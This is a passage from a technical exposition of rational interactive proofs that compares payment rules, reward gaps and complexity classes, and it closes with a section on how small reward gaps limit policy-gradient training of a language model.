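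For a list of queries, the prover also writes out the circuit that produces them and the circuit that uses the answers. The verifier must pay much less for the answers than for the circuit that produces the queries. Otherwise the prover might falsify that circuit to replace the real queries with ones that earn it more.

With this protocol, a single message can persuade the verifier that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Azar points out that, under standard assumptions, classical interactive proofs with a constant number of rounds can't do this for every such formula.

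MA (Merlin–Arthur) is like NP except that the check may use random coins and has a small chance of error. Queries to MA appear when the verifier has polynomial time, because it can then toss so many coins that there are too many possible payments to add up, though random samples can still estimate their average.

The size of the budget matters because a computer with an oracle can search through the possible payments. Suppose every expected payment is a whole number of dollars between 0 and B. For each amount, the computer queries the oracle on whether any message answering "yes" would earn at least that much, and whether any message answering "no" would. The answer that can earn more is the right one, because the truth earns the most. This takes about 2B queries, which the computer can send all at once. The list of queries is short enough to write down if B is polynomial, but not if B is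 4ⁿ.

If counting satisfying assignments had a one-round rational proof with a polynomial budget, then a polynomial-time computer with parallel queries to MA could count them too. Most complexity theorists consider this impossible because it would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever larger classes that begins with NP and adds alternating conditions such as "there is a move such that, for every reply, ...". Azar concludes from this that counting needs an exponential budget, although the argument only rules out polynomial ones. Adding a constant number of rounds doesn't help, because proofs with polynomial budgets and messages still lie within the hierarchy.

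Chen and colleagues show that a second prover can also shorten the messages, from polynomial to logarithmic length, for the questions that parallel NP queries can answer. One prover reports the bits that the verifier would have read in the long message, and the other confirms one randomly chosen bit. The provers can't communicate with each other. If they disagree, they lose 1. If they agree, they receive the original payment divided by twice the length of the original messages, so the shorter messages come with a smaller reward gap.

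Campanelli and colleagues use cryptography instead. Their protocol works for all polynomial-time computations and needs only logarithmic communication and verifier time. However, the verifier must store an encoding of the computation beforehand, and the guarantee applies only to provers with limited computing power.

### The cost of finding the answer

As Azar notes, the penalty must exceed what the prover saves by not computing the right answer:

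budget × gap per unit of budget > cost of the honest work − cost of the lie.

Suppose a threshold gate has a million inputs and each step of computation costs a trillionth of a dollar. If the lie is free, the protocols need very different budgets:

| Protocol | Cost of honest work | Gap per unit of budget | Smallest sufficient budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier payment for the count | $0.000001 | 10⁻¹² | $1 million |
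| Direct bet on the output | $0.000001 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | $1 to $2 |
| Check of one gate in 10 million | $0.00001 | 10⁻⁷ | $100 |

The budget of a million dollars for a millionth of a dollar's worth of work is so large because it guards against a prover who gets a count that is off by only one without doing any work. A more realistic prover saves money by leaving bits unread. If the prover considers each unread bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, skipping one lowers the expected reward by 1/(4n²) of the budget and saves the cost of one step, so a budget of about $4 is enough to make reading every bit worthwhile.

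The condition also assumes that the prover has only one question to answer. A prover who always states that half of the bits are ones earns three quarters of the largest Brier payment without reading any of them. If many questions are waiting, the prover can give two such answers in less time than one honest count takes, and earn one and a half times the largest payment for one question. Raising the payments doesn't solve this, because it multiplies the income from both strategies by the same factor.

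## Proof systems with a constant gap

The protocols for counting and for threshold circuits pay the prover for a number or check one small part of a computation, and the smallest penalty for lying shrinks as the input grows. Classical interactive proofs avoid this, because the verifier's chance of accepting a false claim can stay at 1/3 at any input length. A verifier with enough time to run such a proof can set the rewards so that a lying prover loses a fixed share of the budget.

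### A default payment for "no"

The payment rule in the two-ball example works with any classical proof. The prover receives 1/2 for answering "no". For answering "yes", it receives 1 only if the verifier accepts the proof. If the verifier always accepts an honest proof of a true claim and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, the gap is the 1/6 mentioned earlier.

A default payment of 2/3 doubles the gap. If the default is d, a false "no" costs the prover 1 − d and a false "yes" costs it at least d − 1/3. The smaller of these two amounts is largest when they are equal, which happens at d = 2/3, where both are 1/3.

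| Default payment | Cost of a false "no" | Smallest cost of a false "yes" | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 5/12 | 1/4 |

If the verifier accepts true claims with probability c and false ones with probability at most s, the best default is halfway between c and s, and the gap is (c − s)/2. In the two-ball example, c is 1 and s is 1/4, so a default of 5/8 would raise the gap from 1/4 to 3/8.

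With a gap of 1/3, a $1000 penalty needs a budget of $3000, however long the input is, whereas the Brier payment for a single threshold gate needed $10 million for a 100-bit input. But the verifier has to run a whole classical proof, which usually means reading the entire input, and a verifier limited to logarithmic time can't do that.

The prover never proves a "no". The verifier can rely on that answer because a prover that could prove "yes" would earn more by doing so. But a prover can collect the default reward for "no" without doing any work. Suppose it thinks that only one question in 100 has the answer "yes". Always answering "no" earns 2/3 of the budget, and finding the true answer earns an extra 1/3 only once in 100 questions, so the prover expects the work to add just 1/300 of the budget per question. The reward gap gives this prover little reason to do the work, because the gap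 only penalizes wrong answers and the prover is nearly always right.

### When both answers have proofs

If the prover can prove a "no" as well as a "yes", the verifier doesn't need a default payment. It runs the proof of whichever answer the prover gives and pays 1 if it accepts. The gap is then c − s, twice the gap with the default payment.

*Sumcheck-based delegation of quantum computing to rational server* uses this rule for yes-or-no questions that a quantum computer can answer. The verifier uses an ordinary computer to question two quantum servers, which share entangled particles but can't communicate. It accepts an honest claim with probability at least 2/3 and a false one with probability at most 1/3, so the gap is about 1/3. Each server receives half of the payment, so neither can gain by lowering the total. A single server is enough if quantum computers can't efficiently solve the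 learning-with-errors problem (solving a system of linear equations with small random errors). In that version, the penalty applies only to servers that run in quantum polynomial time.

Counting satisfying assignments can have a constant gap too. A computer can check whether a formula has exactly k satisfying assignments by testing every assignment in turn, reusing the same memory. The question therefore belongs to PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with polynomial memory, and every question in PSPACE has a classical interactive proof. If the prover states a count, proves it and receives 1 when the verifier accepts, a count that is off by one costs the prover at least 2/3 of the budget, whereas it costs 1/4ⁿ under the Brier score.

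The Brier protocol needs one message from the prover, while the classical proof needs a number of rounds that grows with n. Payments matter once the number of rounds is limited, although Musatov and Potapov (2023) remark in *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* that they seem at first to change little, since a verifier can simply pay a dollar for an accepted proof and nothing for a rejected one. With a constant number of rounds, classical proofs stay within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, while rational proofs cover the whole counting hierarchy, a series of classes built from majority questions that contains the entire polynomial hierarchy. However, the differences between the payments in these rational proofs may be exponentially small.

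### Two provers and exponentially long proofs

Two provers can answer harder questions than one. Consider a network with 2ⁿ nodes, too many to list, and a short program that reports whether two given nodes are neighbours. The question is whether three colours are enough to colour the nodes so that neighbours always differ. A suitable colouring would prove that they are, but it has 2ⁿ entries. This question is in NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time), the class of questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time.

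A polynomial-time verifier can check such a proof by questioning two provers who can't communicate. It asks one prover for several entries and the other for one of them. The prover with the single question doesn't know what else the verifier has asked, so its possible replies form a fixed table. The other prover's replies have to match that table, or the verifier may notice. Earlier work on classical proofs showed that one message to each prover and one reply from each are enough for every problem in NEXP.

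Chen and colleagues place the default payment before this proof. The resulting protocol has three rounds, one for the answer, one for the verifier's messages and one for the replies. The provers cooperate to maximize their total payment, which they divide in proportions they fix beforehand.

The verifier can also get answers to the opposite questions, such as whether a network needs more than three colours, by swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no". Classical proofs with several provers cover only NEXP, and most complexity theorists believe that NEXP doesn't contain all of these opposite questions. If they are right, rational provers can settle more questions than classical ones even when every lie must reduce the provers' reward by a constant share of the budget.

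### Questions that take several queries

Some questions need several answers of this kind. Suppose the verifier knows that 11 colours are enough for the network and wants to know whether the smallest sufficient number is odd. It can find out with ten queries, asking whether one colour is enough, whether two are enough, and so on up to ten.

In Chen and colleagues' protocol, the verifier obtains a final answer and a reply to every query. It runs the default-payment protocol on each query and pays the average of the results. If the final answer doesn't follow from the replies, the verifier pays −1 instead. A payment of 0 would be enough, because honest provers always expect at least 1/2.

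If the final answer is wrong but follows from the replies, at least one reply must be wrong. Averaging divides the reward lost on that reply by the number of queries. With k queries and a default of 1/2, the gap is 1/(6k), or 1/60 for ten queries. A default of 2/3 raises the gap for ten queries to 1/30. The table shows what happens with a default of 1/2 if the true number of colours is seven.

| Number of colours claimed | Expected payment | Loss |
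|---|---|---|
| 7 (true) | 0.700 | 0 |
| 6 | at most 0.683 | at least 1/60 |
| 8 | 0.650 | 1/20 |

The verifier can save work by testing only one query, which it picks at random after receiving all the replies. The expected payments stay the same.

The verifier has to fix all the queries in advance. If a later query depends on an earlier reply, the provers may lie early on to reach queries with higher rewards, because a true "yes" earns 1 and a true "no" only 1/2. Suppose the right reply to a query is "no", and that reply leads to another query whose right reply is also "no". Honest provers earn 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If a false "yes" to the first query earns 1/3 and leads to a query whose right reply is "yes", the provers can earn 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 by lying.

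Musatov and Potapov handle dependent queries to a single prover by scaling down the payments for queries that depend on earlier replies, much as Azar did with the layers of a threshold circuit. In the default-payment protocol, each query would need more than three times the weight of all later queries combined, so ten dependent queries would leave a gap below one millionth. The gap is larger if the verifier submits every query that might come up. Ten dependent yes-or-no queries have at most 1,023 possible versions, so the gap is about 1/6,000. For any fixed number of queries, the gap is still constant. According to *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, provers who each maximize only their own payment can handle polynomially many dependent queries with a noticeable gap, but with a constant gap they can settle only the same questions as cooperating provers.

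### How the gap limits the questions

If a question needs k queries, no payment rule can raise the gap far above 1/k. Chen and colleagues prove this by converting any rational proof with a known gap into a list of queries. Their argument is similar to Azar's search through whole-dollar payments.

Suppose that payments lie between 0 and 1 and that every wrong answer costs more than g. Divide the range of payments into intervals of length g/2. For each interval, a computer asks an oracle for NEXP two questions:

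- Do the provers have a strategy whose expected payment lies in this interval?
- Do they have such a strategy that also answers "yes"?

The provers' best strategy lies in the highest interval that any strategy reaches. It earns over g more than any strategy that gives a wrong answer, so no such strategy can lie in the same interval. Every strategy in that interval therefore gives the right answer, and the oracle's reply to the second question reveals that answer.

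The oracle can answer both questions because a strategy is a very long table of what each prover would reply after every possible series of messages. In exponential time, a computer can use this table to run the protocol for every possible outcome of the verifier's coin tosses and average the payments. The table therefore serves as the proof that such a strategy exists.

There are about 2/g intervals, so the method takes about 4/g queries. If a question has a rational proof with a gap of 1/60, about 240 parallel queries can settle it. So a question that needs at least k parallel queries can't have a rational proof with a gap much above 4/k. The default-payment protocol with a default of 2/3 reaches a gap of 1/(3k), so a better payment rule could increase the gap by a factor of at most about 12.

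The size of the gap therefore determines which questions several cooperating provers can settle:

| Gap | Questions | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| constant | those that a polynomial-time computer can answer with a constant number of parallel queries to NEXP | P^∥NEXP[O(1)] |
| noticeable | the same with polynomially many queries | P^∥NEXP |
| exponentially small | those that an exponential-time computer can answer with parallel queries to NP | EXP^∥NP |

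The last row covers every rational proof with several cooperating provers. The queries to NP may be exponentially long, which makes them as powerful as short queries to NEXP. For these problems, Chen and colleagues use an exponential-size circuit in which some gates produce the queries, special gates answer them, and others use the answers. The verifier picks one gate at random and asks one prover for the gate's value and inputs. It asks another prover for one of the same values, so no prover has to send the whole circuit.

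The provers might falsify an ordinary gate to turn a query whose answer is "no" into one whose answer is "yes", which pays twice as much. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the loss from a false gate twice as large as the possible gain from a changed query. Each query also has its own part of the circuit, so one false gate can't change several queries. Honest provers then earn the most, but the verifier finds a single false gate with only exponentially small probability.

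In 2018, Chen and colleagues found a similar correspondence for one prover who sends a single message to a verifier with very little memory. This verifier can run for polynomial time and read the whole input, but it can store only about log n bits and toss about log n coins. For a million-bit input, that is enough memory to keep track of a few positions. With a gap of about 1/k, the verifier can decide the questions that a polynomial-time computer can answer with about k parallel queries to NP, a class written P^∥NP[k].

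For example, it could check whether the largest group of mutual friends in a social network has exactly 50 members. This takes two queries, one about a group of 50 and one about a group of 51. The gap is 1/6 with a default of 2/3, so a $1000 penalty needs a budget of $6000. Checking whether the size of the largest group is odd may take a query for each possible size, and the gap then shrinks as the network grows.

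The converse holds for NP because the prover's message has polynomial length and the verifier's few coin flips have only polynomially many outcomes. The message is therefore a short proof that a certain expected payment is possible, and a computer can check it by going through all the outcomes.

### What cheaper protocols cost

The classical proof for NEXP is complicated, and the verifier's work and messages grow polynomially with the input length. Chen and colleagues also designed a protocol in which the communication and the number of coin tosses grow only linearly. The verifier's work does too, apart from a few arithmetic operations on long numbers.

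The protocol starts from a standard form of NEXP questions: can someone fill in an exponentially long table of bits so that it satisfies N conditions, where N is also exponential and each condition depends on three entries of the table? It then works as follows:

1. One prover answers "yes" or "no" and states how many conditions the table satisfies. A "yes" must come with the full number, N.
2. The verifier picks two conditions at random. It asks this prover for the six entries that they depend on, and the other prover for one of the six.
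3. The verifier pays −1 if the provers disagree, and 0 if they agree but the first condition fails. Otherwise, it pays a scaled-down Brier score for the stated number, using the second condition as the test.

In earlier protocols with the Brier score, the prover had no influence on the true share. Here the provers choose the table, and therefore the share they will report. A truthful report earns the highest expected Brier payment when the outcome is certain, and the outcome is as certain for a table that fails every condition as for a perfect one. Without a further check, the provers could fill in a table that fails every condition, report this truthfully, and collect the full Brier payment. The check on the first condition prevents this, because such a table always fails it and earns 0.

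The protocol is efficient, but its reward gap is tiny. If the best table satisfies all the conditions but one, a false "yes" lowers the provers' reward by less than 0.2/N². Chen and colleagues left open whether a similarly efficient protocol could have a noticeable or constant gap.

Using a second prover to shorten the messages, as in the 2018 paper by Chen and colleagues, also lowers the gap. If the original messages had C bits in total, the verifier checks one random bit and detects a disagreement between the provers with probability at least 1/C. Dividing the original payment by 2C keeps any gain from disagreeing below the expected penalty.

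The gap shrinks further because the verifier pays nothing when its random choice falls on a bit that it wouldn't have read. If it would have read t of the C bits, the old gap is multiplied by t/(2C²) in total. With a million bits, of which the verifier would have read 20, a prover loses only a hundred-billionth as much by lying as it did before.

Reducing the number of rounds can shrink the gap even more. Chen and colleagues show that when the gap is constant or noticeable, two provers and three rounds are always enough to keep it so. But their general method for compressing any protocol with several provers to this size makes every gap negligible. One prover reports a whole conversation from the original protocol, and the verifier asks the other to confirm a single message in it, which requires knowing the earlier messages. Waiting for the first prover's report would take two more rounds,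 so the verifier sends the second prover a random guess at those messages. The verifier pays nothing unless the guess matches the report, which almost never happens.

### From payments to acceptance

By contrast, the conversion by Chen and colleagues to payments of exactly 0 or 1 reduces the gap by at most half. The reduction comes only from rounding, which is needed because a few extra coin tosses can't produce every probability exactly. A gap of 1/60 requires seven extra tosses, which have 128 equally likely outcomes. If the original payment is 0.7, the verifier pays 1 for 90 of these outcomes and 0 for the rest, so the expected payment is about 0.703. Rounding raises an expected payment by less than 1/128, which is less than half of 1/60.

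The result works as a classical proof of "yes" only if the best expected payment on every "yes" input is noticeably higher than the best on every "no" input. The default-payment protocol meets this condition. With a default of 2/3, the best payment is 1 on "yes" inputs and 2/3 on "no" inputs, so enough repetitions will distinguish them.

The protocol with ten queries doesn't meet this condition. With a default of 1/2, honest provers expect 0.75 if the network needs six colours, 0.70 if it needs seven and 0.65 if it needs eight. The expected payment for seven lies between those for six and eight, so no single threshold separates odd from even. The direct bet on the majority of assignments has the same problem. An honest prover expects about 0.6 whether 40 or 60 per cent of the assignments satisfy the formula, although the right answers are opposite.

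*Sumcheck-based delegation of quantum computing to rational server* gives a related condition, which requires an honest "yes" to earn noticeably more than any false "yes" on another input. A protocol can satisfy this even if its reward gap is exponentially small, for example because a false "no" earns almost as much as an honest "yes" on the same input. If a protocol satisfies the condition, the verifier can turn it into a classical proof, repeat that proof to reduce the errors, and turn the result back into a rational proof with a constant gap. The paper's own one-round protocols for a single server don't satisfy the condition. If every yes-or-no question that a quantum computer can answer efficiently had a protocol that satisfied it in a constant number of rounds, all those questions would lie in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

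## Short proofs for NP and widening a gap by repetition

For questions in NP, the default payment gives a large gap if the prover may send a long message. Suppose the question is whether some assignment satisfies a formula with n variables. If the prover must send a satisfying assignment to prove "yes" and receives a default payment of 1/2 for "no", every lie costs the prover half of the budget, but proving "yes" takes n bits. Much shorter messages are possible, but they eliminate almost all of the gap.

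### A one-bit proof

In 2014, Guo and co-authors found a rational proof for every NP question in which the prover sends a single bit, "yes" or "no". The verifier then tests one random assignment out of N = 2ⁿ. Campanelli and colleagues describe the proof as a scaled-down version of Azar and Micali's counting protocol. The verifier can set the payment as Guo and co-authors do for threshold gates, treating "yes" as a claim that exactly one assignment satisfies the formula and "no" as a claim that none does, and paying the Brier score for that claim. A wrong answer may then cost the prover as little as 1/4ⁿ of the budget.

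A bet does better, by a simple calculation that is not in the paper. Let "yes" pay 1 if the random assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, and let "no" pay a fixed 1/(2N). The expected payment for "yes" is 0 if no assignment satisfies the formula and at least 1/N if any does. A lie therefore lowers the prover's expected reward by at least 1/(2N), which for 20 variables is about half a millionth of the budget. This gap is still negligible, and the verifier still has to read the whole formula.

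### Trying every conversation

Guo and co-authors also proved that such short proofs can't achieve a noticeable gap, at least when they are public-coin and non-interactive. In a public-coin proof, the verifier's messages are its coin tosses, so it has no secrets from the prover. In a non-interactive proof, the prover sends one message and the verifier doesn't reply. The gap can't be noticeable because the verifier could try every message itself and see which earns the highest reward, as Morimae and Nishimura argue for one-bit answers. This works for any message of logarithmic length. For example, 3 log₂ n bits allow only n³ messages.

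Campanelli and colleagues extend the result to conversations. Suppose that all the messages together, including the verifier's, have about log₂ n bits, that the verifier runs in polynomial time, and that an honest prover always leads it to the right answer. If the gap is noticeable, the verifier can answer the question alone. For simplicity, let payments lie between 0 and 1 and let the prover state its answer first. The verifier then does the following:

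1. It lists every possible conversation. With log₂ n bits, there are about n.
2. For each conversation, it computes the payment k times with fresh coin tosses and takes the average.
3. It works backwards from the ends of the conversations. Wherever the prover would speak, it keeps the value of the best available message. Wherever it would toss coins itself, it averages over the outcomes.
4. It compares the values that this gives for "yes" and "no", and picks the higher.

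If the averages were exact, the third step would give the highest expected payment any prover could get after each answer, and the right answer would be ahead by at least the gap g. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of k sampled payments between 0 and 1 differs from the true mean by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2kt²). Choosing the best message and averaging over coin tosses never increase the largest error. So if every sampled average is within t = g/3 of its mean, both final values are within g/3 of the truth, and the right answer stays ahead by at least g/3.

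Taking k = (9/2g²) × ln(6M) samples for each of M conversations keeps the chance of any bad average below 1/3. With 1,024 conversations and a gap of 1 per cent, the verifier computes about 393,000 payments per conversation, or 400 million in all, which is easy for a computer. But if the gap is 1/4ⁿ, as in the one-bit proof, k grows at least as fast as 16ⁿ, so the argument does not cover that proof.

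The third step differs from the published argument, in which Campanelli and colleagues compare the best-paid single conversation that ends in "yes" with the best-paid one that ends in "no". That comparison is correct if the prover speaks only once, but with interaction a conversation may pay well because of lucky coin tosses. Suppose "no" pays 3/4, and a false "yes" pays 1 if the verifier tosses heads and 0 if it tosses tails. The best conversation that ends in "yes" pays 1, but a prover who says "yes" earns only 1/2 on average. Averaging the payments over the verifier's tosses fixes the proof, so the theorem still holds.

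If satisfiability had such a proof, every NP question would be in BPP, the class of questions that a computer with random coins can answer in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists think this is impossible. Campanelli and Gennaro (2017), in *Efficient Rational Proofs for Space Bounded Computations*, had already ruled out somewhat longer conversations, whose length is a power of log n. But they had to assume that NP questions stay hard even for computers with somewhat more than polynomial time. They needed this stronger assumption because there are so many possible conversations, about 10³⁰ for (log₂ n)² bits and n = 1,000.

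Short proofs are so weak because the gap must be noticeable. Musatov and Potapov show that if any gap will do, one message of logarithmic length is enough for exactly the questions in PP, the class of majority questions, which contains all of NP. Even then, a one-message protocol for deciding whether the number of satisfying assignments is odd needs a message whose length grows at least linearly, if it uses the formula only to test random assignments.

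### Long messages and limited provers

When the prover sends a satisfying assignment, only the assumption about length fails. A verifier who tried every message would be searching for a satisfying assignment.

Another option is to limit the prover's computing power. The prover can then commit to a long assignment by sending a short fingerprint of it, and later reveal only the few details the verifier asks for. Because fingerprints are shorter than assignments, many assignments share each one. There may therefore be conversations in which a false "yes" earns the full payment, but finding one would require breaking the cryptography. A rational argument only has to make lies unprofitable for provers who can't do that. The verifier's search through all conversations would include the fraudulent ones, so it could no longer infer the right answer from the highest payment.

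The conversations in such an argument are also longer than log n bits. Campanelli and colleagues note that their figures omit a factor that depends on the security level. For example, twenty messages of 256 bits make 5,120 bits, which is much shorter than a million-bit assignment but far too long for anyone to try every possibility. This extra length is necessary because a prover with modest computing power could search all conversations of logarithmic length and find a profitable lie.

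The guarantee for NP covers less than that of a rational proof. If the formula is satisfiable, an efficient prover that doesn't know a satisfying assignment loses a noticeable amount, so it has a reason to look for one, but the definition gives no guarantee if the formula is unsatisfiable. This weaker guarantee suits a buyer who wants to pay people for having certain data. Campanelli and colleagues give the example of rewarding anyone who stores particular parts of Wikipedia.

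Limiting the prover's computing power also helps with polynomial-time computations. *Rational Sumchecks* (Guo, Hubacek and colleagues, 2015) handles all of them in one round, and the verifier doesn't have to read the whole input. According to Campanelli and colleagues, the method relies on computationally heavy encryption and greatly increases the prover's work. Their own protocol, mentioned earlier, takes more rounds but is practical on ordinary hardware. It reduces the work partly by using cryptography only for the prover's private data. For calculations on public data, the verifier uses a rational proof that follows one random path through a circuit.

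### One random path

The path protocol comes from Campanelli and Gennaro's *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs* (2015). They wanted to ensure that a prover has no reason to give quick wrong answers when it has many tasks waiting, and they achieved this for some circuits of limited depth.

Suppose the verifier wants to know how many of eight bits are ones. A circuit can add the bits in pairs, then add the four sums in pairs, then add the last two sums. The true count is 5, and the prover claims 6.

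1. The prover states the two numbers that the last gate adds. If they don't add up to 6, the verifier pays nothing. If they do, at least one is wrong.
2. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the two numbers, and the prover states the two numbers behind it.
3. The verifier checks that sum and tosses again. It is now at a gate that adds two input bits, which it reads for itself.
4. The verifier pays 1 if every check succeeded and 0 otherwise.

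A lying prover does best by making only one of the two numbers wrong each time. The verifier then follows the error through both coin tosses with probability 1/4 and detects the lie by checking the input bits. Otherwise it reaches correct numbers and pays the full reward. The gap is 1/4 for eight bits and 2/n for n bits, if n is a power of 2.

The Brier payment for the same count has a gap of 1/n². With 128 bits, a $1000 penalty needs a budget of about $16.4 million under the Brier payment and $64,000 under the path protocol. The earlier proof that no payment rule can beat 1/n² doesn't cover the path protocol, because it assumed one message and one random test, and the path protocol's prover has to answer follow-up questions. But the earlier limit of q/n for a verifier who reads only q of the n bits still applies, because flipping any bit changes the count. The path protocol reads two bits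 and reaches this limit exactly.

If each gate has two inputs and the circuit has depth d, the verifier tosses d − 1 coins and catches a lie with probability at least 1/2^(d−1). For a balanced circuit with T gates, the depth is about log₂ T, so the probability is roughly 1/T. Azar's check of one random gate has the same gap, but it requires the prover to write out the value of every gate, whereas here the prover sends only a few numbers for each layer.

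Deep circuits are a problem because 100 layers could reduce the gap to 1/2⁹⁹, even if the circuit has only a few thousand gates. Campanelli and Gennaro avoid this in the 2017 paper for long computations that use little memory. The prover states the complete contents of the machine's memory halfway through the computation, and the verifier chooses one half at random. They repeat this on the chosen half until one step is left, which the verifier checks. If any part of the computation ends in a wrong result, at least one of its halves must contain an error. The verifier therefore catches a lie with probability about 1/T in a computation of T steps, after about log₂ T rounds.

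### Repeating the test

A single pass costs the verifier little, but the penalty is small. For T = 2²⁰, or about a million gates, a $1000 penalty needs a budget of more than a billion dollars. The verifier can widen the gap by making r passes with fresh coin tosses and paying only if all of them succeed. An honest prover always passes. A liar survives each pass with probability at most 1 − 1/T, whatever it learned from earlier ones, so the gap is at least

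1 − (1 − 1/T)^r.

When the gap is small, this is close to r/T. The table gives the number of passes for T = 2²⁰, assuming each pass checks 20 gates.

| Gap | Passes | Budget for a $1000 penalty | Gates checked, compared with the whole circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| about one millionth | 1 | $1.05 billion | 0.00002 times |
| 1% | 10,539 | $100,000 | 0.2 times |
| 50% | 726,818 | $2000 | 14 times |

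At a gap of about 5 per cent, the verifier checks as many gates as the circuit contains. For a larger gap, it would do less work by running the computation itself.

Campanelli and Gennaro call the single pass a weak interactive proof, because the verifier nearly always accepts a false claim. After about 1.1 × T passes, the verifier accepts a false claim less than a third of the time, which makes the test an ordinary classical proof. The payments allow the verifier to stop much earlier.

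To keep the verifier fast, Campanelli and colleagues let the gap shrink slowly as the computation grows, for example as 1/∛T. This takes about T^(2/3) passes, which is small compared with the input length n if T grows more slowly than n^1.5. In an appendix to the full version of the paper, they put the liar's loss at about 5 per cent for T = 2²⁰. But the cube root of 2²⁰ is about 102, so the loss is just under 1 per cent. A loss of 5 per cent would fit a computation of about 8,000 steps. The version they published in 2024 omits the appendix.

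For counting ones, no method that reads the same number of bits could do much better than repetition. The verifier reads at most 2r bits in r passes, so the gap can't exceed 2r/n under any payment rule, and repetition comes close to that bound while the gap is small.

### Why averaging doesn't widen the gap

The verifier could instead pay 1/r for each successful pass. This would make the payment less noisy but leave the gap at 1/T, because a liar would still expect up to 1 − 1/T, just as from a single pass. With r passes the liar is about r times as likely to fail at least once, but each failure loses only 1/r of the budget, rather than all of it as under the all-or-nothing rule.

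Campanelli and colleagues use the same principle when their protocol checks several calculations. The verifier pays the smallest of the separate rewards. Each path test pays the full reward or nothing, so the prover receives a reward only if all the tests succeed.

The all-or-nothing rule works so well because an honest prover never fails. It does little to widen the gap with the Brier score, even after the verifier converts the payment into a chance of winning the whole budget. The table shows this for the earlier formula with 3 satisfying assignments out of 8.

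| Wins required | Chance of payment for the true count | Chance for a count that is off by one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.766 | 0.750 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.563 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.316 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 0.0048 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |

The difference never even doubles. After four wins it starts to shrink, because the honest prover is also losing most of the time.

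## A two-answer policy trained by gradient

The earlier sections assume that the prover knows which answer earns the highest reward on average, but this assumption doesn't hold for a language model in training. The model produces answers and receives a random reward for each, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward gap can therefore influence the model only through a limited number of these rewards.

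The simplest case has one question and two possible answers. The model gives the true answer with probability p and the false one otherwise. The true answer earns a higher reward on average, by the gap g, but each reward also depends on the verifier's coin tosses. The standard deviation s measures how much a reward typically differs from its average.

### The signal and the noise in an update

Policy gradient training makes a sampled answer more likely in proportion to how far its payment exceeds a baseline, such as the average of recent payments. The model has a score for each answer, and the score for the truth minus the score for the lie is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true answer. After each answer, the training program multiplies the excess over the baseline by a learning rate, and by 1 − p if the answer was true or −p if it was a lie. It adds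 the result to the score for the truth and subtracts it from the score for the lie.

Suppose a lie pays μ on average, the truth pays μ + g, and the baseline is B. Before the learning rate comes in, the expected change is

p(1 − p)(μ + g − B) − (1 − p)p(μ − B) = p(1 − p)g.

The baseline cancels. *Small steps no more* (2025), by Jincheng Mei and co-authors, gives the same expression. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, where it is 1/4. It falls to about 0.01 if the model tells the truth 1 per cent of the time, because the model then rarely samples the answer it should learn.

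The noise depends on s. If the baseline is close to the average payment and the gap is small, the excess is almost entirely random, with variance s². True answers then contribute p(1 − p)²s² to the variance of the change and lies contribute (1 − p)p²s², for a total of p(1 − p)s². *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) finds the same signal and noise in a continuous-time model of this training.

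Averaging over m answers divides the variance by m. The signal therefore equals the standard deviation of the noise when

m = s² / (p(1 − p)g²).

This is the two-answer case of a statistic called the gradient noise scale. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) showed that the noise scale predicts the largest useful batch of samples in many kinds of training, including for the video game Dota 2. The noise scale also rose as training progressed. The value given by the formula rises too, because p(1 − p) shrinks as the model approaches certainty.

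If payments are 0 or 1 and average about 1/2, their standard deviation s is about 1/2. With a reward gap of 1/6, the signal matches the noise after 36 answers if the model starts at p = 1/2, and after about 900 if it starts at p = 0.01.

### How many samples each gap needs

When the signal is only as large as the noise, the estimated gradient still points towards the lie about one time in six. It is safer to take 4/g² samples of each answer. The difference between the two average payments then has a standard deviation of about 0.35g, and the lie has the higher average only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

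A better method of comparison wouldn't reduce the number of samples much. In *On the Complexity of A/B Testing*, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) prove a lower bound for any method that uses the results so far to determine when to stop sampling two options and is reliable whatever the gap. For normally distributed payments with s = 1/2 and a 1 per cent chance of error, the bound is about 3.9/g² samples per answer. It is almost the same for payments of 0 or 1 that average about 1/2.

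| Gap per unit of budget | Example from earlier sections | Samples of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | default payment of 1/2 | 144 |
| 1/60 | ten queries with the same default | 14,400 |
| 10⁻⁴ | Brier payment for counting 100 bits | 4 × 10⁸ |
| 2⁻²⁰ | direct bet on the majority, 20 variables | 4 × 10¹² |
| 4⁻²⁰ | Brier payment for the count, 20 variables | 5 × 10²⁴ |

Collecting the samples for the last row would take about 150 million years at a billion samples a second. A noticeable gap needs only polynomially many samples, so a verifier could also try every short message and find the best-paid one.

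The table assumes that s is 1/2, but some payment rules are much less noisy. For the formula with 3 satisfying assignments out of 8, the Brier payment for the true count is either 0.609 or 0.859, so s is 0.12. Turning that payment into a chance of winning the whole budget raises s to 0.42. This doesn't affect a rational prover who cares only about the average payment, but a learner needs about 12 times as many samples to estimate it as accurately.

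The path protocol, which follows one random path through a circuit, has even less noise when the gap is small. An honest answer always receives the full payment and a lie fails with probability g, so a single failure shows that an answer is a lie. With a gap of 2⁻²⁰, about 4.8 million sampled lies give a 99 per cent chance of at least one failure, whereas the table's rule requires about 4 trillion samples.

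This saving depends on the baseline. If the baseline is close to the full payment, successes hardly change the model and failures change it a lot. With a baseline of 0, every success causes a large change, and the number of samples is again of order 1/g².

If the path protocol makes r passes per answer, rewarding the prover only when all of them succeed widens the gap. Rewarding the average of the passes reduces the noise instead. The two rules are about equally good for a learner with a good baseline, since under either one the signal matches the noise after about 1/(rg) sampled lies.

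### What happens over a whole training run

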